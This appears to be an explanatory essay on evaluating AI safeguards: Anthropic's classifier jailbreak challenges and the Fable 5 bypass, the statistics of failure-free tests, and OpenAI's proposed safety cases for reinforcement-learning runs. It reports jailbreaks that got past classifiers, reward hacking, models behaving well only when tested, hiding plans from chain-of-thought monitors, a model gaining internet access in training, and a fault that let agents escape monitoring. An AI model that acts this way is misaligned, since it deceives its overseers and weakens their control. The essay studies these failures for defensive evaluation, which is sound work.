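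One report looked at first like a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a bug in the software around the classifiers. The bug let the model continue for up to 128 tokens, roughly 100 words, after the classifier had flagged an answer. Because the fault was in ordinary code, a careful reader of the source could have found it, while a test of the classifier's scores alone would have missed it.

### Seven days in February

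The public challenge ran from 3 to 10 February. According to Anthropic's updated web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people took part, in more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. All of them got past the first question, and four got past all eight, on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged that one of the four had used a universal jailbreak and another had come close. The other two had detailed answers to all eight questions, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four 55,000 dollars in total.

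A single success disproves a claim that a layer is foolproof, but a failed attempt shows only that these people did not find a way through in the time they had. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, yet if it had planned a five-day challenge, it would have reported that nobody had completed it. Prize money may have contributed to the later successes, since Anthropic announced its first prizes, of $10,000 and $20,000, on the third day.

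Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to try out the instructions to find out. A company can also watch for users who repeatedly set off its classifiers, and retrain the classifiers when someone gets past them. These are fair points, although a criminal can take longer than a week and has no reason to report a success.

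The marking also had faults. The marker, a Claude model, refused to mark about 1 percent of all submissions and 10 percent of those for the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that running the marker again would have changed the result for 0.26 percent of all submissions. It re-marked the work of two people who had stopped at the last question, and neither passed.

### The limit after a run without failures

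A test without failures can still put a limit on how often a layer fails, if the trials are of the right kind. Suppose that a layer misses each harmful message with the same probability p, whatever happened to the others. The probability that it blocks n messages in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely such a run becomes. Statisticians usually take as the upper limit the value of p at which the run would have had only a 5 percent chance:

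(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 blocked messages and no misses, the limit is about 1 percent. If the true miss rate were above that limit, the test would have produced at least one miss at least 95 percent of the time. A tester needs about 3,000 trials without a miss to show that the rate is below one in a thousand, and about 3 million to show that it is below one in a million. One miss in n trials raises the limit to about 4.7/n. (The limit of 3.6 percent given earlier for Llama's 100 messages follows a stricter convention, which uses 0.025 instead of 0.05.)

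For some purposes these numbers are far too large. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a program that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, the kind of requirement engineers set for flight controls. A program that just meets this requirement fails about once in 10 billion hours, so the expected wait for a first failure is 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years.

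Butler and Finelli also considered whether testers could establish such low failure rates sooner by repairing each fault as they found it and extending the trend. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after its programmers removed one fault, but on less than 0.1 percent after they removed six. On that trend, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs. But each remaining fault shows up more rarely than the one before, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. They conclude that testing cannot establish such low failure rates. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise finds that the levels of reliability anyone can scientifically justify claiming are "relatively modest".

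A guardrail classifier is easier to test than flight software in one respect, because a company can run it on many messages at once without waiting for a flight to end. The company's computers could run 3 million trials, but someone would have to find 3 million different harmful messages and confirm that each is harmful. At a minute each, that would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person. A language model could do it faster, but if it made marking errors at the challenge's rate of 0.26 percent, they would be 2,600 times as frequent as the failures that the test is supposed to rule out.

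Nobody has a proof that would make such counting unnecessary for Anthropic's classifiers, and similar classifiers failed the formal check that Kezins and colleagues devised.

### Why the limit does not hold against attackers

The calculation assumes that the test messages resemble those the layer will receive in use. Attackers break this assumption on purpose. Suppose a classifier misses one in a billion of all possible messages. A test on 3 million random messages would almost certainly find no misses, and the calculated limit of one in a million would be correct for random messages. But an attacker who finds a message the classifier misses can send it every day and share it with others, and the classifier will miss it every time.

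The February challenge shows how wrong the formula can be. Assuming chats were spread evenly over the week, participants had held about 214,000 by the end of the fifth day, and nobody had completed all eight questions. The formula treats each chat as an independent trial, so it would have given a chance of success of less than one in 70,000 per chat. Four people succeeded in the next two days. The chats were not independent, because participants learned from refusals, and a thousand variations on one idea may amount to little more than one trial.

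Counting people instead of chats gives a more realistic figure, since most participants worked separately. The first test had 183 active participants and no universal jailbreak, so the limit is 3/183, or 1.6 percent. That means up to one in 60 similar people might still have succeeded with a similar effort. In the public challenge, which had different questions and participants, 4 of 339 people, or 1.2 percent, got the model to answer every question. A limit of 1.6 percent sounds much less impressive than thousands of hours without a success, but it would have been a better guide to that result. We can still infer little from it about a better-equipped attacker, such as a government laboratory.

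A layer may also be used in ways the test didn't cover, even when no one is attacking it. Sharma and colleagues tested a chatbot on a fixed list of questions, and they leave open how the classifiers would perform elsewhere, for example in an agent that reads documents and runs programs.

### The 2026 version

Further testing exposed more weaknesses in the 2025 design, and Anthropic replaced it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions. The main change was to judge each answer together with the question, because some answers look harmless on their own. The final version starts with a check that takes very little computation. This check is a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model has already calculated, much like lines six and seven of the classifier code shown earlier. The system then sends the most suspicious 5.5 percent of traffic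 to a larger classifier and combines the two scores.

Participants again had eight questions to get the model to answer. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that got answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight questions | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost, 2025 design = 100 |
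|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final version clearly uses less computation, but the evidence that it is harder to break than the previous version is weak. At the previous version's rate, 198,000 attempts would have uncovered 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, so finding one is about what we would expect with no improvement. At the 2025 design's rate, the average would have been 3.7, but even then one or none would turn up by chance more than one time in ten. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between versions, and the versions guarded different Claude models.

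Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. The public challenge had produced one in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, there would be a 63 percent chance of finding none in 1,736 hours. The final version may well be much stronger, but this test was too short to show it.

Cunningham and colleagues also report that no participant in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the third version, but that experts outside the programme found several for the same classifiers, with a lot of effort and automated tools. The table does not include the experts' jailbreaks.

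### A bypass at Fable 5's launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around them and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. After the American government learned of this, it imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone until 1 July.

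Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much the finding mattered. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had set the classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, as a margin of safety, and it believes the bypass only let through requests of that kind. In ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems*, the company says that no developer can currently offer "perfect" resistance to jailbreaks, and that a narrow jailbreak is no reason to recall a product. If Anthropic's tests are right, the bypass did little harm, but it showed three days after the launch that the layer was not foolproof.

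Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests. In the remaining cases, according to the company, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure covers one technique that Anthropic already knew about when it trained the classifier, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block a new one. Anthropic doesn't state how many attempts the figure is based on. It also says that researchers at CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Their opinion is more independent than the company's, but it doesn't include a failure rate.

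Anthropic changed the safeguards again in August. At launch, it had blocked almost all questions about biology. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" was enough to make the system switch to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announces a retrained classifier that reduced such switches by about 85 percent. The company says it checked that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful requests, but gives no figure for how many the classifier misses, so users cannot tell whether it has become easier to get past.

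After each retraining, the count of successful trials restarts at zero. Old results may still be a reasonable guide if the change is small, but nobody can confirm that by comparing the old and new weights. By contrast, a programmer who raises the bank wrapper's limit from 500 to 600 dollars can see exactly which requests will get a different answer.

### Staged demonstrations and how to improve them

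Anthropic let outsiders choose the attacks, whereas in an ordinary sales demonstration the vendor chooses them. A vendor whose layer blocks only 60 percent of attacks can try 20 beforehand, find about 12 that the layer blocks, and show the customer 10 of those. The customer sees all 10 blocked, so he can't tell this layer from one that blocks 99.9 percent.

If the customer instead draws ten attacks at random from a collection the vendor has never seen, the weaker layer has a 0.6 percent chance of blocking all ten (0.6¹⁰), while the stronger one has a 99 percent chance. The result is now strong evidence, even though the number of examples is the same. The customer should also include some harmless requests to rule out a layer that refuses everything.

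Outsiders can do this only if they have proper access. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to a weaker model. These organisations were measuring the model's abilities, not its safeguards, but people testing safeguards also need to know which model produced an answer and whether a classifier intervened.

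The criteria for success should be set before the test. The February challenge had four successes if success means getting detailed answers to all eight questions, two if it means finding a universal or nearly universal jailbreak, and one if it means finding what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. A company that chose afterwards could pick the most flattering criterion. Anthropic published guidelines in advance and reported all four successes, though it applied the guidelines itself. The length of the test should also be set in advance, because a company free to end it at any time could have done so on the fifth day.

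Publishing failures matters because a 95 percent limit can be wrong by chance. If 20 companies had layers that all missed exactly one attack in a hundred, and each tested its layer on 300 random attacks, on average one would see no misses and announce a miss rate below 1 percent. If the other 19 kept quiet, customers would hear only about the lucky one. Anthropic's papers are useful partly because they report the coding mistake, the marking errors and the experts who succeeded where the paid participants had failed.

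Testing also has to continue after updates. A company can save every attack that has worked and rerun them all against each new set of weights, which takes little effort and shows whether an old weakness has come back. Finding new weaknesses takes people who are free to try whatever they like. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it opened a new programme for researchers to report jailbreaks and promised to share new safeguards with government testers. If it publishes how many people try, for how long and against which version, outsiders can calculate a limit for each version.

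## OpenAI's proposal to require safety cases before training

Even with a limit on a classifier's miss rate, whether a developer should go ahead with a system depends on who might attack it, what else would stop them and how much harm a single miss could do. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power bring such considerations together in a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally full safety cases, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

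In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader, often another program, rewards the attempts it scores as successful. Frontier models are the most capable ones. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had already given two reasons for strengthening its safeguards: its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability the company classes as critical. In September another model in training gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, three days after the proposal came out.

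### What OpenAI would require

The technical part of the proposal covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, which describes all three, they apply only to reinforcement learning, not to a model's later use inside or outside the company.

Alignment training means training a model to act as its developers intend. Reinforcement learning can undermine this if the model learns to earn the reward without doing the task, for example by tampering with the test that grades its work. Rewarding such tricks makes the model more likely to cheat again. OpenAI would have AI agents and people check the training data for these loopholes, and would adjust graders to penalise models that exploit them. Developers would also measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, since it may behave well only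 then, and would block the run if the results crossed set thresholds.

Automated graders would not see the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, because a model that loses reward for writing down a bad plan may learn to follow the plan without writing it down.

For containment, developers would repeatedly use partly trained versions of the model to attack its sandbox and every service it could reach during training, then close the gaps. They would also keep unalterable records of what agents did. For monitoring, a live system would watch for harmful actions and alert a staff member. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

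According to the same article, several senior managers, including the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case, and each could veto the run. The managers in charge would be held accountable in their performance reviews for the case and for any incident. OpenAI also wants "pre-mortems", in which staff describe beforehand how a run could go wrong.

The evidence in such a case would therefore come mostly from data reviews, alignment tests, attacks on the sandbox and analysis of earlier runs. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because unexpected behaviour can emerge at each new level of capability.

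OpenAI has since applied at least some of the proposal. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, it says that it has introduced safety cases, that a model needs a safety review to advance from each stage to the next, and that it considers training without live internet access the responsible approach. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI has also built a control that stops a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. However, OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a safety case for any of its training runs, so the public can't tell how closely its safety cases follow the proposal.

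### A safety case for the bill-paying agent

A developer's safety case has to show that a system is safe enough, not that nothing can go wrong. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, set the standard at "acceptably safe", and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk. Under either standard, someone first has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

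The argument starts with a main claim and the conditions under which it holds. The developer breaks the claim into sub-claims, gives evidence for each, and records any known doubts.

Suppose a bank wants to offer the household's bill-paying agent to all its customers. Two checks control the agent's access to the accounts: the ten-line wrapper, with its 500-dollar limit, and a guardrail classifier that blocks invoices it scores as fraudulent. The bank's main claim is that it should expect to lose no more than 50,000 dollars to false invoices over the next six months. The claim holds provided that no more than 10,000 false invoices arrive in that time and nobody changes the wrapper or the classifier.

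| Sub-claim | Evidence | Known doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No single payment exceeds 500 dollars | A machine-checked proof about the wrapper | The `bank` library or the Python interpreter may have a fault |
| 2. The agent can't move money without passing both checks | A code review of every program that can reach the accounts | The reviewers may have missed a route, or the bank may be running a different version |
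| 3. The classifier misses at most 1 percent of false invoices | A test in which it blocked all of 300 false invoices chosen at random | Fraudsters may write invoices unlike those in the test |
| 4. If losses rise above the expected level, the bank will notice and stop payments within a day | Incident monitoring, with practice alarms | Customers may not notice small losses |

If the classifier misses 1 percent of 10,000 false invoices, the agent may pay 100 of them, losing 50,000 dollars at 500 dollars each. To reach its figure, the bank needs both the proof, which limits the size of each loss, and the test, which limits the number of losses. It also needs the second sub-claim to close the route gap.

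The safety case is still incomplete because its calculation assumes that a false invoice leads to only one payment, and no sub-claim covers this. If the agent paid a false invoice ten times, the bank could lose 5,000 dollars, and all four rows of the table would still be true. The bank could fix this by making the wrapper refuse a second payment on the same invoice and proving that it does so. Because the bank has written out its argument, a critic can find a missing step like this, which would have been hidden in a stack of test reports and certificates.

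A security flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, shows why the doubt about versions in the second row matters. OpenAI found the flaw while testing its defences after the September incident. According to The Straits Times, Brotli's programmers had fixed the cause in the source code in February, before anyone knew it affected security, but had not released a new version. Someone who reviewed the latest source code that summer would not have found the flaw, even though users were still running the version that contained it.

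Incident monitoring supports a different kind of sub-claim from the other evidence, because it shows whether the safety case is still true. After three months and 5,000 false invoices, the bank should have paid no more than about 50. If customers have reported 80 such payments, the third sub-claim is almost certainly wrong, and the bank has to stop and find out why.

A miss rate from a fixed set of examples is a poor guide to what determined attackers will achieve, so a safety case about misuse needs other evidence. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), by Clymer and colleagues, some of them at the UK AI Security Institute, presents a safety case for an AI assistant that could help people do serious harm. A hypothetical developer has red-teamers attack the assistant's safeguards and estimates how much effort it takes to get past them. The developer then uses a mathematical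 model to estimate how far that effort would deter misuse, and keeps updating its risk estimate after release. Effort is a better measure than a miss rate here, but the result also depends on how many people would try to misuse the assistant and how persistent they would be, which are very hard to measure.

### Two layers that miss the same messages

Developers often respond to doubts about one safety layer by adding another. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* that using several layers reduces its dependence on any single safeguard. Additional layers reduce the risk less if they fail on the same inputs as the others.

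If two layers each miss 1 percent of harmful messages, it is tempting to multiply the rates and conclude that only 0.01 percent get past both. This is correct only if the layers fail independently. The general rule is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Out of 100,000 harmful messages, the first layer misses 1,000. If the second layer misses 1 percent of those, 10 messages get through. If it misses 30 percent of them, 300 get through, which is 0.3 percent of the total and thirty times as many. The second layer may still miss only 1 percent of all harmful messages, so testing the two layers separately would give the same results in both cases. In the worst case, the second layer misses the same 1,000 messages as the first, and all of them get through.

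Layers can make the same mistakes even if different companies built them. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 messages are in a language that appears in few training examples. Each layer misses 550 of these and 450 of the other 99,000, or 1 percent overall. Even if each layer misses messages in that language at random, the second will miss about 55 percent of the 550 that got past the first, or about 303. It will also miss about two of the 450 others that got past the first. The joint miss rate is again about 0.3 percent, because both layers are more likely to miss messages in that language.

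A developer can measure the overlap by running the second layer on harmful messages that the first has missed. Collecting 300 misses from a layer that misses 1 percent takes about 30,000 harmful messages. As with a single layer, the result applies only to messages like those in the test.

The bank's two checks should fail together less often than two classifiers would, because they work differently. A false invoice for 5,000 dollars may get past the classifier, but the wrapper will still block the payment. Both checks would still fail if a payment took a route that avoided them.

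Faults can also combine across layers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a test of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI, the American testing centre, found two security faults that its experts at first thought useless to an attacker because of other protections. They then combined the faults with an attack on the AI model and got past those protections about half the time. A safety case that dismissed each fault separately as harmless would have been wrong.

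The layers that OpenAI relies on during training may also be linked. The company says its monitors work better when a model writes down an intention to cheat. A model that has learned to deceive may leave out such intentions, so a failure of alignment could also make the monitors less effective. In October, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported a more ordinary fault that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had fixed every fault affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

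### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

Someone who sets out to argue that a system is safe may look mainly for evidence that it is. This happened with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the aircraft's safety case should have revealed the danger, but the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. The inquiry also criticised the company that was meant to give independent advice on the work.

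OpenAI's pre-mortems and vetoes are a reasonable response to this problem, because they make it someone's job to argue against going ahead. But everyone with a veto is a senior manager at the company. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff. Using performance reviews to hold managers responsible may make them take more care to prevent incidents, or may make them reluctant to classify anything as an incident.

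Much of a safety case also rests on judgement that nobody can quantify. The bank can calculate a limit for its classifier but not the chance that its reviewers missed a route to the accounts, so it can't calculate how likely its main claim is to be true. Numbers don't remove the problem if developers choose them arbitrarily. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) objects that AI companies had not rigorously justified the thresholds in the risk policies they had published by then. A doubt stated in words is often more honest than an invented probability, and an outsider can at least question it, but someone still has to judge whether the doubt is serious.

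A safety case can also address only the risks the developer has thought of. This is one of thezvi's worries about the proposal. He considers it a good list that would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice, but he doubts that completing the list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also wants OpenAI to record a misalignment incident whenever a model attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it. This would make the company's records much more informative about its safety layers. For example, a count of successful escapes would miss the alignment failure when a sandbox blocks an escape attempt.

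### Who checks the developer's work

The usual remedy for a developer marking its own work is to let outsiders mark it. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four groups of "embedded assessors", who will examine parts of its work from inside the company. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers.
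- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and will receive documents from its safety cases.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo's assignment looks much like part of a safety case. Apollo will test four claims about "subversion", meaning covert action against the developers' intentions: that training did not encourage it, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Apollo will publish its conclusions and say which questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may remove confidential information from the reports, but not findings for being unfavourable.

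This is less than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, and that Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company hasn't approved. OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for such work, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. thezvi points out that none of the four assignments is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Outsiders would need that check to know whether each training run had a proper safety case beforehand.

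Outside reviewers need enough time as well as access. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

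Anthropic has gone further with METR, giving six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, although they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public. Other evaluators work under more restrictive terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic both choose their own evaluators, much as Huawei paid for the centre in Banbury. However, no government body supervises these arrangements as the Oversight Board supervised that centre.

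All of these are promises or contracts. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. The accord provides for an external auditor, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomed the accord but argued that one company breaking its voluntary commitments would be enough to put the public at risk.

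The duties in force are narrower than the proposal. Neither California's law on frontier AI nor the EU's AI Act requires a developer to have an outsider approve a safety case before a training run. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company manages serious risks under both laws. Its processes apply to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight.

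On 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation that would come closer to this. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, independent safety tests, embedded evaluators and government power to block unsafe models. He also suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successors. Anthropic has begun to assess the risks of its own training and plans to try a 14-day waiting period.
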